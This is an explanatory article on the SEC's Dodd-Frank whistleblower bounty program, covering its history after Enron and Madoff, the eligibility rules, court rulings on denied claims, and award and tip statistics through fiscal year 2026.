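# The Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Bounty Program and Employees as Fraud Detectors

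## What is the SEC whistleblower program, and why was it created?

The SEC whistleblower program pays people who report violations of US securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the markets in shares, bonds and other securities. Congress created the program in July 2010 through Section 922 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which it passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Section 922 added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, so lawyers refer to the program by either number. The SEC (2011) then wrote the detailed rules.

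Under the program, a person voluntarily gives the SEC original information, which must come from that person's own knowledge or analysis and be new to the SEC. If the information leads to a successful enforcement action in which the violators must pay more than $1 million in penalties, surrendered profits and interest, the SEC owes the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of what it collects. The whistleblower can be an employee of the company but does not have to be. Awards come out of a dedicated fund, which is financed entirely by sanctions that violators have paid, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

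### Securities fraud and the gatekeepers

Securities fraud is, roughly, deceiving people in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. A company can commit it by reporting revenue it never earned, and a fund manager can commit it by sending clients statements of trades that never happened. The false statement or omission must concern something a reasonable investor would care about. For the most serious charges, the SEC must also show that the deceiver knew the truth or was reckless about it. Insider trading, which is trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty, falls under the same body of law.

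Ordinary investors cannot inspect a company's books, so they rely on gatekeepers to catch wrongdoing. Gatekeepers are outside professionals, such as auditors, whose approval a company needs. In theory, a gatekeeper with many clients has little reason to help one of them lie, because its reputation is worth more than any one client's fee. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company being checked usually pays the gatekeeper.

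Auditors are the most important case, and they promise less than many people assume. A public company must have an independent accounting firm audit its annual accounts. The auditors test samples of transactions, confirm some balances with banks and customers, and give an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly. They offer "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, which is a high standard but not a guarantee. Auditors do not check every transaction, and much of their evidence consists of documents supplied by managers, who can work together to forge them.

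By 2010 Congress had seen several kinds of gatekeeper fail. In its report on the bill that became Dodd-Frank, the Senate Banking Committee (2010) recalled a 2003 settlement that included $1.4 billion in fines, in which ten of the largest securities firms faced charges over misleading or fraudulent stock recommendations. It also quoted the law professor John Coffee on the credit rating agencies, which grade the riskiness of bonds and had badly misjudged mortgage securities before the crisis. Coffee complained that, unlike accountants, who at least conduct audits, the rating agencies made no significant effort to verify the facts behind their models. They took the data from the bonds' issuers, who in most cases also paid for the rating.

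### What employees gained after Enron and WorldCom

Employees may see false accounting entries being made. Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. WorldCom, a telephone company, followed in July 2002 after recording billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments. Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest accounting firms in the world, had audited both. Employees at both companies had spotted the trouble. Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, warned its chairman in writing months before the collapse, and Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team at WorldCom found the false entries.

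Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave such employees a way to report concerns and legal protection from retaliation. Section 301 requires the audit committee of every listed company's board to have a procedure for receiving complaints about accounting, including confidential and anonymous ones from employees. Section 806 forbids public companies to retaliate against an employee who reports suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation can file a complaint with the Department of Labor and seek reinstatement and back pay.

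The Senate Banking Committee noted that companies often argued that Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects whistleblowers from retaliation, did not cover their subsidiaries. Dodd-Frank closed off that defence. A larger limitation was that Sarbanes-Oxley did not reward employees for their information. The committee said that whistleblowers often face a choice between telling the truth and "career suicide". An employee who reported a fraud, lost the job, sued and won everything available would end up roughly where he or she had started, some years later, and could have avoided that risk by staying quiet.

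### Markopolos and Madoff

A fraud detected by an outsider pushed Congress towards paying for information. Bernard Madoff ran a well-known brokerage in New York and, alongside it, a secretive investment business that was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. He confessed in December 2008. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at another investment firm, had worked out the fraud about nine years earlier. According to Time magazine, his boss asked him in late 1999 to study how their firm might match Madoff's returns, and Markopolos concluded that nobody could do so legally.

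Harry Markopolos first wrote to the SEC about Bernard Madoff in May 2000 and tried again in 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2008. His 2005 submission, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about thirty warning signs. Madoff claimed to hold shares and protect them with options, but he reported trading options in unrealistic volumes, and his returns were far too steady for that strategy. In testimony printed in the House Financial Services Committee's *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), Markopolos estimated that the scheme's nominal size was $3 billion to $7 billion when he first wrote and $50 billion by the end.

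The SEC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, searched some 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people to establish how the agency had handled the warnings about Madoff. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) summarised the resulting report for the Senate. Between June 1992 and December 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff, counting the successive versions of Markopolos's as one. It carried out two investigations and three examinations, but its staff never confirmed with an independent third party that Madoff's trades had happened.

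SEC examiners came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992 they wanted the records of the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for brokers, but got them from Madoff instead of from the company. In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices examined him at the same time without knowing it, until Madoff told one team about the other. One team drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for independent trading data, but never sent it because reviewing the data would have taken too long. In the other examination, a financial institution that Madoff had said cleared his trades replied that his account showed no activity for the period in question, but the official who received the reply did not follow up.

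Markopolos's 2005 memo led to an enforcement investigation, but the staff spent most of it on side issues such as whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They asked whether he had held any options on a certain date, learned that he had held none, and did not follow up. They also turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. Kotz found no sign that corruption or personal ties had influenced any of this, but he found that the examinations helped Madoff, who cited them to reassure hesitant investors.

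Some of the SEC staff's scepticism about Markopolos's memo concerned money. In internal SEC emails from November 2005 (Lamore, Nee and colleagues, 2005), Peter Lamore wrote that Markopolos's motives were "to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud". The SEC had no power to pay for a tip about a Ponzi scheme, and Markopolos knew it. The finance blogger Skinner (2008) reproduced the passage of the memo in which Markopolos noted that no reward was due and that he was reporting "because it's the right thing to do". Lamore was not entirely wrong, though, because Markopolos had added some language in case the fraud turned out to be front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders), for which he thought a reward might be available. The exchange shows that, with any bounty, officials may hold the prospect of payment against the informant.

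The Madoff case is a somewhat awkward argument for paying whistleblowers, because the SEC repeatedly received excellent information for free and failed to use it. Many of the remedies Kotz was considering in 2009 therefore dealt with the handling of tips: logging them, setting deadlines, assigning them to people who understood the subject, and checking trades with third parties. The case better supports rewards as a way to reach people who never wrote in. Kotz identified none of the six complainants as an employee of Madoff's, although the scheme depended on staff who fabricated records, and in 2014 a federal jury convicted five former employees of helping him. A promise of money might have persuaded someone in that office to report the fraud, ideally before that person was too deeply involved to come forward.

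### From the old bounty to Section 922

The SEC already had a bounty program, but only for insider trading. Congress had created it in 1988, after the 1987 stock market crash. The SEC could pay an informant up to 10% of the civil penalty it recovered, but it did not have to pay anything, and an informant who got nothing could not appeal to a court. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of the SEC's Bounty Program* (2010), the agency had paid a total of $159,537 to five people in more than twenty years. Some enforcement staff who had handled applications admitted that they knew nothing about the program. About thirty people who applied between 2005 and the start of 2010 never heard the outcome. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, told a House subcommittee in March 2009 that for people with information about other kinds of fraud, the main reward was "the good feeling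 you get of having done something important".

Congress was rewriting financial law in 2009 and 2010 because of the financial crisis, and the Madoff affair largely explains why the bill included a whistleblower section. The Obama administration proposed one in June 2009, the SEC sent Congress its own draft, and both chambers considered versions of the proposal. Markopolos testified in favour, citing figures showing that whistleblower tips had exposed 54.1% of the fraud schemes uncovered in public companies, against 4.1% for external auditors. Those figures cover only detected frauds and leave out any that audits deter, so they are weak evidence on their own. Researchers have since studied more carefully how fraud is detected.

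The Senate Banking Committee considered a guaranteed minimum award the critical component. People deciding whether to risk their careers need to know how much they could receive, and the earlier offer of up to 10%, at the agency's discretion, had persuaded few. The Senate bill therefore set awards between 10% and 30% and let whistleblowers challenge award decisions in court. Finch McCranie's *New SEC Whistleblower Program Approved by Senate in Financial Reform Bill*, a law firm's account of the negotiations, credits the Senate with insisting on an enforceable right that the House version had lacked. The firm represents whistleblowers and had advised the Senate's staff, so it is not a neutral source, but the final law did keep the 10% minimum. Section 922 also bars employers from dismissing, demoting or harassing whistleblowers.

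### The False Claims Act, and what Congress left out

*Qui Tam* (Doyle, 2021) traces the idea of paying informers a share of the proceeds to a Kentish king's declaration of 695, which gave half the fine for working on the Sabbath to whoever informed on the offender. The main American example is the False Claims Act, a Civil War statute against people who defraud the federal government, which Congress strengthened in 1986. The Senate committee said it modeled the SEC program directly on one that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had run since 2006 for reports of unpaid tax. But the False Claims Act had long shown that rewards could work on a large scale, and the SEC consulted both the IRS and the Justice Department, which administers the Act, when preparing its own proposal.

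The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery, in what is called a qui tam suit. The whistleblower files the case and notifies the government, which has 60 days to decide whether to take it over. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone for a share of up to 30%, a higher maximum than when the government joins. This option matters because the Department of Justice joins fewer than a quarter of the suits. Recoveries were large well before Dodd-Frank. GAO's *Information on False Claims Act Litigation*, a briefing by Congress's audit office, put them at over $15 billion for fiscal years 1987 to 2005. Cases started by whistleblowers brought in 64% of that, and the whistleblowers received more than $1.6 billion.

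The False Claims Act did not help someone like Markopolos, because it covers fraud against the government and Madoff's victims were investors. Section 922 extended the reward to securities fraud but did not let whistleblowers sue in the SEC's place. An SEC whistleblower submits information and gets no award if the agency decides not to investigate. If Section 922 had been in force in 2005, Markopolos could have received a large award only if the SEC had acted on his memo, which it failed to do. With something like a qui tam suit, he could have tried to put the evidence before a judge.

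There are reasons to be wary of giving informers that power. Doyle recounts how qui tam statutes in early modern England produced a class of professional informers who dug up forgotten laws and threatened to sue in order to extort settlements. Leaving the decision with the SEC also lets the agency weigh cases against each other when it cannot pursue them all. Still, in Section 922 itself, Congress ordered a study of whether people who had already tried to pursue a case through the SEC should be able to sue the fraudsters on behalf of the government and themselves, though it has not given them that right.

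## How does a tip become an award?

If the SEC can use a tip, it first builds a case against the violator. The whistleblower can apply for an award only after the SEC has won or settled that case, and the application is a separate proceeding with its own deadlines and eligibility rules. The outcome often depends on what the whistleblower did years earlier, in the weeks around the first disclosure.

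### Filing the tip

A whistleblower reports to the SEC on Form TCR, short for "Tip, Complaint or Referral", online or by post, and declares under penalty of perjury that the information is true to the best of his or her knowledge. Someone who first phones or emails an official must send in the form within 30 days to be eligible for an award. The SEC waives this deadline for people who did not know about the form, if they file it within 30 days of finding out or hiring a lawyer and otherwise clearly qualify.

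A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous must have a lawyer, who checks the client's identity, keeps a signed copy of the form and deals with the SEC on the client's behalf. The client must reveal his or her identity to the SEC before it will pay an award. With limited exceptions, the SEC may not release anything that could identify a whistleblower, even one who gave his or her name from the start. It therefore usually blacks out the case name and award percentage in the orders it publishes, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it treats similar claimants alike.

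### From tip to enforcement action

Enforcement staff read the tips, looking for specific, credible and timely information, and pass the promising ones to investigators. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, although two people sent about 12,000 of them.

Investigators can demand documents and take testimony under oath. SEC investigations are confidential, so whistleblowers may hear little for years, but some work closely with the staff. In a case the SEC decided in September 2025, the whistleblower explained complicated dealings among many entities, identified the key witnesses and documents, and helped the staff prepare subpoenas.

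When the staff believe they can prove a violation, they ask the commissioners for permission to sue in federal court or start an administrative proceeding. Many defendants settle. If the final orders impose more than $1 million in monetary sanctions, the case becomes a covered action. The whistleblower can then also seek a share of the money that certain other authorities, such as the Department of Justice, collect in cases based on the same information.

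### The application

The SEC posts a notice of each covered action on its website, and whistleblowers have 90 calendar days from the posting to apply for an award. They have to watch for the notice themselves, since the deadline applies even if they haven't seen it.

The Claims Review Staff, a group of enforcement officials, then issues a preliminary determination that recommends either a denial or an award of a certain percentage. The claimant can ask to see the record behind the recommendation and has 60 days to contest it. For claims that plainly fail, the SEC has a shorter procedure, the preliminary summary disposition. In fiscal year 2025, it used this procedure 198 times and issued 114 ordinary recommendations to deny and 82 to pay. About a fifth of these first decisions therefore favoured the claimant.

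The commissioners make the final decision. They usually adopt a recommended award without much discussion if the claimant accepts it. For example, the SEC's short *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026) of 25 June approved an award of about $20 million after the claimant gave written notice that they would not contest it. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC granted awards to 48 people and issued final denials to 275. It made 65 individual awards the following year, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

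Many failed claims have little to do with the case. People can scan the list of notices and apply for awards in cases they contributed nothing to. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people in fiscal year 2025. People with real information also lose, generally because they fail one of the tests in Section 922, which requires that the information be provided voluntarily, be original, and have led to the successful action.

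### Coming forward before anyone asks

Information is voluntary if the whistleblower provides it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask for it. The other authorities include Congress, any federal agency, a state attorney general or securities regulator, and the securities industry's self-regulatory bodies. An answer to such a request is not voluntary, even if the person was free to refuse. A person who volunteered the same information to one of the other authorities before hearing from the SEC still meets the requirement. Information is not voluntary if the person already has a legal duty to report it to the SEC.

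The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this test in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rogers, 2026). Doe had told the news media about misconduct at a large company, and SEC staff opened an investigation after reading the coverage. Within days, a congressional committee asked him for an interview and documents. Some months later, the SEC asked to join his upcoming interview with other agencies. Doe cooperated, but he didn't submit Form TCR until more than eleven months after the SEC first contacted him. Doe said nobody had mentioned awards until he hired a new lawyer.

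The SEC accepted that Doe's information was original and had led to a successful covered action, but refused him an award because he had not come forward voluntarily and had sent in Form TCR too late. In April 2026 the court upheld the refusal on the first ground and did not rule on the second. Doe had a reasonable argument that Congress expected some whistleblowers to talk to reporters, since under Section 922 information that has appeared in the news can still be original if the whistleblower was a source for it. Rogers replied that the originality test concerns where the information came from, while the voluntariness test concerns how it reached the government. Doe also pointed out that the IRS program, on which Congress modelled this one, can pay people who went to the press first. But the IRS statute has no voluntariness requirement, so Rogers concluded that Congress had deliberately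 added one to Section 922.

Doe also argued that the SEC was penalising speech to the press, in breach of the First Amendment. The court answered that he lost because he did not tell the SEC in time, and would also have lost if he had told nobody. He could have contacted a reporter and the SEC on the same day and kept his claim.

### Information the SEC did not have

Original information must be new to the SEC, but the whistleblower does not need first-hand knowledge of it, so an employee can report what a colleague said. Analysis based entirely on public material, like Harry Markopolos's reasoning about Madoff's returns, can also count if it reveals something that is not generally known. Allegations copied from a newspaper, a court hearing or a government report do not count unless the whistleblower was their source.

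Three people failed to win awards in a case about pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up a cheap share and then sell it. The SEC had brought an action over schemes run by the investor Barry Honig and decided to give Daniel Fisher nearly a third of the sanctions, close to the legal maximum. The three appealed, and Bloomberg Law's *Pump-and-Dump Whistleblowers Seeking SEC Awards Lose Appeal* (2025) reports that the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected all of their claims. The court found one petitioner's tips "not helpful because the Commission already had that information". It also upheld the SEC's finding that a patent lawyer for one of the companies had not provided information jointly with another person. Doing so would have entitled him to share that person's credit.

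The Eighth Circuit treated newness and usefulness more or less together, and in practice they are hard to separate. A whistleblower cannot know whether someone else has already reported the same facts, so each month of waiting adds a risk that he or she has no way to measure.

### Information that led to the case

Under the SEC's rules, information can lead to a successful action in three ways. It can cause the staff to open an investigation, reopen one or look into new conduct, provided the resulting case is based at least partly on what the whistleblower reported. If the staff are already investigating, the information must contribute significantly to the success of the case. The employee can also report inside the company, which then passes the matter to the SEC, as long as the employee reports to the SEC as well within 120 days. Claimants have asked the courts to recognise other routes.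 Justia's *Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022) summarises a D.C. Circuit decision that allowed the SEC to recognise only these three.

The SEC relies largely on its own investigators' accounts to decide these claims. When the D.C. Circuit (2025) reviewed one denial, the SEC relied on staff declarations that the petitioner's tip had not helped the case in any way, and the court saw no persuasive reason to doubt them. A claimant can hardly prove otherwise without knowing what information the investigators used. The petitioner argued that this was unfair, but raised the objection too late for the court to consider it.

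One employee who relied on her company missed the 120-day limit. According to the D.C. Circuit (2026), she reported internally, the company told the government, and the SEC investigated and recovered a penalty before she sent it her own information. She argued that her complaint had led to all of this, but the SEC denied her claim because she had given it nothing directly during the investigation.

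### The September 2026 ruling

In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled against another man who had gone to the press first, this time because of the "led to" test. He had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme, but the court denied him an award because he gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*.

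Jones (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers*, adds that the journalist helped bring the evidence to federal investigators, and that an SEC official urged the journalist to have the man file a complaint. The court ruled 2–1 that the man's later submission had not contributed to the enforcement action, although the majority accepted that his disclosure had started the investigation. Jones, who is fighting her own whistleblower case in Florida, writes as a strong critic of the ruling.

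The result follows because the SEC counts only what the whistleblower personally sends it. The investigation was already open when this man's form arrived, so the form could not have caused it. The form also could not contribute much, because it repeated facts that the investigators already had from the journalist. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, criticizes this approach in *The Importance of NWC's Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC*, which concerns a case before the Eleventh Circuit. The Center objects that the SEC will pay for a form that prompts an investigation but not for a public disclosure that prompts one, even when the whistleblower later files a form with the same facts.

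The SEC's position makes the most sense when a source goes to the press and the agency finds out months later from a published story. Section 922 was meant to bring information to the SEC quickly, and paying such a source would give others little reason to hurry. The position makes less sense here if Jones is right that the journalist helped get the evidence to investigators, because the journalist's involvement would then have done the SEC little harm.

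The ruling's effect on future tips depends on who goes to the press first. A well-advised whistleblower can avoid the problem by filing Form TCR before calling a reporter. The people most likely to lose out are those who have never heard of the program, so the prospect of an award cannot have motivated them. Paying them could still encourage others, who would hear that the SEC rewards people for useful information. Stephen Kohn, who argued the April case for John Doe, told an interviewer that the September decision would discourage whistleblowers from approaching journalists.

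### Auditors, compliance staff, lawyers and officers

Some of the people best placed to see fraud face extra limits on claiming an award, because the SEC does not count what they learn in certain roles as independent knowledge. Directors and officers cannot claim an award for allegations that other people bring to them or for what they learn through the company's system for handling violations, but an executive who witnesses a fraud directly can claim one like anyone else.

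The exclusion is broader for compliance staff and internal auditors, and for outside firms that do such work or investigate possible violations for the company. Their job is to find problems so that the company can fix them, and a bounty might tempt them to save their findings for the SEC. They can nevertheless receive an award, as can directors and officers, in any of these situations:

- They reasonably believe that telling the SEC is necessary to stop conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
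- They reasonably believe that the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since they told the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or their supervisor. If those people already knew, the 120 days run from when the whistleblower learned of the matter.

The SEC has used these exceptions. In 2014 it awarded more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties who had reported a problem internally and turned to the SEC after the company did nothing for 120 days. In 2015 it awarded between $1.4 million and $1.6 million to a compliance officer who had reason to think investors were about to suffer substantial harm.

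Outside auditors generally cannot claim an award for reporting a client's violations that they discover in a legally required audit. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act already requires an auditing firm to raise illegal acts with the client's management and board, and in serious cases to make sure the SEC learns of them. Congress did not want to pay individual auditors for going around that procedure. However, an auditor can seek an award for reporting that his or her own firm failed to follow it, as a junior auditor might if the firm were helping a client hide a fraud.

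Lawyers cannot claim an award for information they learn from confidential communications with a client or while representing one, unless the SEC's conduct rules for lawyers or their state's ethics rules permit disclosure. Quimbee's *Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* describes an in-house lawyer in Florida who learned that someone had misappropriated money raised in a securities offering and reported it to the SEC. His tip led to an enforcement action against the company and some of its executives, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the denial of an award because he had not made the tip to serve his client's interests, according to Law360's *D.C. Circuit* (2024).

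Employees of regulators and law enforcement bodies cannot receive awards for information they come across at work. People convicted of a crime connected with the case are also ineligible.

### Setting the percentage

Once the SEC decides that someone qualifies, it chooses a percentage between 10% and 30%. The significance of the information usually matters most. A whistleblower can also earn more by helping the staff with the investigation and any trial, reporting something of particular interest to law enforcement, such as a fraud that is still taking investors' money, or using the company's internal reporting system.

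The SEC can lower the percentage for three reasons: the whistleblower unreasonably delayed reporting, took part in the misconduct or profited from it, or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC granted awards in 31 covered actions. It reduced eight awards for delay, four for participation or profit, and none for interference.

A person who helped commit a fraud can still receive an award, though reporting it brings no immunity from prosecution. When calculating the award, the SEC excludes any sanctions the whistleblower has to pay, as well as sanctions on a company that rest substantially on conduct the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated. These rules therefore offer much more to a minor participant, such as a clerk who typed false statements for Madoff and regretted it early, than to whoever designed the scheme.

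For smaller cases, the SEC has largely stopped weighing these factors. Since December 2020, it has presumed that a whistleblower should receive the full 30% when it expects the maximum award to be $5 million or less. The presumption applies only if delay, culpability and interference with internal systems do not count against the whistleblower. The SEC can still pay less if the whistleblower gave only limited help, or if the full 30% would conflict with the public interest or the program's aims. The presumption was still in place when the SEC reported to Congress in February 2026.

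If the SEC collects $10 million and one whistleblower qualifies, the maximum award is 30%, or $3 million, which is below the $5 million limit. With no negative factors, the whistleblower can expect the whole $3 million. If the whistleblower waited too long to report, the presumption no longer applies, and the SEC can choose any amount from $1 million to $3 million.

The presumption applies only up to about $16.7 million collected, since 30% of that is $5 million. As a result, a larger recovery can leave the whistleblower with less money. At $16 million collected, a typical whistleblower can expect $4.8 million, while at $20 million the award could be anything from $2 million to $6 million.

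With $100 million collected, the SEC must pay all successful claimants a combined total of between $10 million and $30 million. If the SEC chose 25% and found that one person had exposed the fraud and another had later supplied useful documents, it might give them 20% and 5%, or $20 million and $5 million. The second person could receive less than 10% because the minimum applies to the combined award. Where the presumption does not apply, the SEC may not choose a lower percentage merely because the sum seems too large.

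### Payment from the Investor Protection Fund

These percentages apply to the money that the SEC collects, and a court can order a fraudster to pay far more than they have left. If a court orders $100 million and the SEC collects $40 million, whistleblowers can receive at most $12 million. They receive nothing if the SEC collects nothing. In September 2025, the SEC granted an award to the whistleblower who helped the staff prepare subpoenas, but it paid no money because it had not collected any.

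Such an award may still pay out later. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026), dated 8 April, awarded the claimant a percentage of sanctions "collected or to be collected", with more than $500,000 due at once. If the SEC later recovers more from the violator, it owes the claimant the same percentage of that amount.

Money that investors recover outside the SEC's own case may not count toward an award. John McPherson, a forensic accountant, and John Barr, an investor, say that their information prompted the SEC's 2012 suit against Life Partners Holdings, a Texas insurance business. The SEC gave them a fraction of what they thought they deserved. They also wanted a share of the money recovered in a bankruptcy case, but the Fifth Circuit ruled that the SEC did not have to pay it, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Tipsters Lose Appeal of Award in Texas Insurance Fraud* (2024) reports.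 The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices to Skip SEC Whistleblower Awards Over Insurance Fraud* (2025).

Helping the SEC collect sanctions does not necessarily earn an award either. National Law Review's *Recent SEC Whistleblower Award Denial* (2026) criticises an August 2025 order denying an award to a person who had shown that a defendant in an earlier SEC case was misrepresenting his or her finances to evade sanctions. The information helped the SEC recover money that could go to harmed investors. The article calls the denial a narrow reading of the rules and warns that it could make sanctions harder to collect. This seems plausible, because an associate who knows where a fraudster keeps money now has less reason to tell the SEC.

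The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund. When the fund's balance falls below $300 million, the SEC tops it up with sanctions that it is not distributing to victims, so an award does not normally reduce what victims get back. The fund held about $319 million at the end of fiscal year 2025. The SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million that year, much of it for awards from earlier years, and granted a little over $60 million in new awards.

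### Appealing to a court

A claimant has 30 days from the final order to appeal to a federal appeals court. The court can review a refusal to pay, but not the percentage, as long as the total is between 10% and 30%. It accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and overturns the SEC's judgement only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The court decides for itself what the statute means.

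Claimants often weaken their appeals by waiting until they reach court to raise an argument. In the April 2026 case, John Doe argued that "voluntarily" ordinarily means "willingly", which would have covered his cooperation with investigators. This may have been his best argument about the statute, but the court refused to consider it because he had not raised it with the SEC.

Doe did win on another issue. The SEC can exempt a claimant from its requirements when this serves the public interest and is consistent with protecting investors. Doe had asked for an exemption, citing two earlier cases in which the SEC had waived the voluntariness requirement. The SEC refused in a footnote, on the grounds that an exemption would not encourage people to come forward early. Rogers held that repeating a rule's purpose does not explain why a particular person should be held to it, especially one whose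 information had produced a significant case. The court sent the request back to the SEC to reconsider and give adequate reasons for its decision.

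## What has the program produced since 2011?

The SEC paid its first award in August 2012, giving a whistleblower just under $50,000, or 30% of what it had collected in the case by then. Its largest award, $279 million to one person, came in May 2023, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The SEC Announces a Record Breaking Year for Its Whistleblower Program*. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) puts the total at more than $2.2 billion, awarded to 444 people, by September 2024. Over the next two years, the total rose to more than $2.4 billion and 557 people, although the SEC counts a person twice if it rewards them in two separate orders.

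The government's fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September, so FY2026 ended in September 2026.

| Fiscal year | People awarded | Dollars awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2021 | 226 | about $1.1 billion | about $5 million |
| 2022 | 103 | $229 million | $2.2 million |
| 2023 | 68 | nearly $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
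| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The totals for FY2023 to FY2026 are the SEC's own. Those for FY2026 come through Smoak, who cites the report the agency issued on 16 November 2026. The dollar total for FY2022 comes from Cointelegraph's *SEC issues record whistleblower award of $279M*. The row for the first decade is the running total in the SEC's (2024) letter to Senator Charles Grassley, minus FY2022 and FY2023.

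A few very large awards account for much of the money awarded. The $279 million award made up almost half of the FY2023 total and exceeded the SEC's total for the year before. In FY2024 two people shared about $98 million from one case. In April 2026 the SEC granted more than $50 million, about a third of that year's total, to someone who had reported a company for misleading investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

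The average award in FY2025 was low by recent standards but not the lowest ever, since the only award in FY2012 was under $50,000. Whistleblower Network News, a specialist news site, wrote partway through FY2026 that the average had reached a historic low, but its own figures contradict this. It counted $88 million for 25 people, or about $3.5 million each, which is nearly three times the FY2025 average.

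The site is more convincing on how unevenly the SEC's money is distributed. Three of the 25 people received $50 million, $20 million and $7 million, while the other 22 received about half a million dollars each on average. Fourteen received less than $500,000, so the median was also below that amount. The median is more useful than the average to an employee wondering whether a report is worth the risk to their career.

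### Tips, and the two people who send thousands of them

The number of tips has grown much faster than the number of awards, but part of that growth comes from two individuals who send the SEC thousands of tips a year. The agency has disclosed their approximate share of the total since FY2023.

| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | From the two individuals | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
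| 2020 | 6,911 | – | – |
| 2021 | 12,210 | – | – |
| 2022 | 12,322 | – | – |
| 2023 | 18,354 | about 7,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | about 14,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

When the SEC announced that tips had risen 49% in FY2023, a commentary on JD Supra took this as proof that people knew about the program and were comfortable using it. It added that the increase of 6,032 tips was more than the SEC had received in any full year from 2012 to 2019. A year later, the SEC disclosed the two serial tipsters. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm where a former head of the SEC's whistleblower office is now a partner, therefore added a caveat to the FY2024 record. Excluding the pair's tips, the FY2023 count was slightly lower than the full FY2022 total.

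Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* concluded from the FY2024 figures that the program was levelling off. That was a fair reading at the time, but in FY2025 the number of tips rose by about a third, excluding those from two people who filed in bulk. The other real jump was in FY2021, when total tips rose by 77%, assuming those two people were not already filing in bulk that year.

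The SEC office that reads incoming material processed more than 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals of every kind in FY2023. In April 2024 it had 22 attorneys, three accountants and three market surveillance specialists. That is about 1,400 items a year per person, or six every working day. At this rate, the pair's 14,000 tips in FY2024 would have occupied ten people full time, though the staff presumably handled them faster.

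Orrick (2026), another law firm, reports a still larger figure for FY2025, a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, nearly 19% more than the year before. This total includes ordinary complaints from the public and referrals from other bodies, and only about half of it is whistleblower tips.

When filing in FY2025, whistleblowers classified 28% of their tips as market manipulation and 27% as fraudulent offerings, in which someone sells investors a bad or non-existent investment. Only 11% concerned corporate disclosures and financial statements, the area that auditors examine. The SEC did not say whether these percentages include tips from the two serial tipsters, who sent more than 40% of all tips and could badly distort the figures.

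### Awards and denials

The SEC issued 48 awards and 275 denials in FY2025, so about 15% of the people who received a final decision got an award. The rate was much higher earlier in the decade. In its letter to Grassley, the SEC listed 114 awards and 201 denials for FY2021, a rate of 36%. The rate was 41% in FY2022 and 32% in FY2023. In FY2024 the SEC issued 163 final orders, which implies about 116 denials and a rate of 29%.

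Between FY2024 and FY2025, the number of final decisions roughly doubled, from 163 to 323, while the number of people awarded hardly changed. Smoak, whose firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become "more stingy". It may instead have been clearing out hopeless claims, since it made heavy use in FY2025 of its short procedure for claims that plainly fail. Outsiders cannot tell whether it also started to reject good claims without seeing them.

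Only a small minority of the people who send tips apply for an award. The SEC received about 12,000 tips a year in FY2021 and FY2022, and has since rewarded between 47 and 68 people a year. That is very roughly one award for every 200 tips.

### Years between a tip and a payment

The waiting periods in the rules add up to about six months for a claimant who contests the first decision, including 30 days in which any commissioner can ask for further review. These periods follow an investigation that may have lasted years.

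The staff's work takes much longer. Lawyers in the Office of the Whistleblower, which administers the program, ask the investigators for sworn accounts of what each claimant contributed. They then draft a recommendation, which two other legal offices review if it favours an award. If the claimant objects to the preliminary determination, the lawyers analyse the objections and write a new recommendation.

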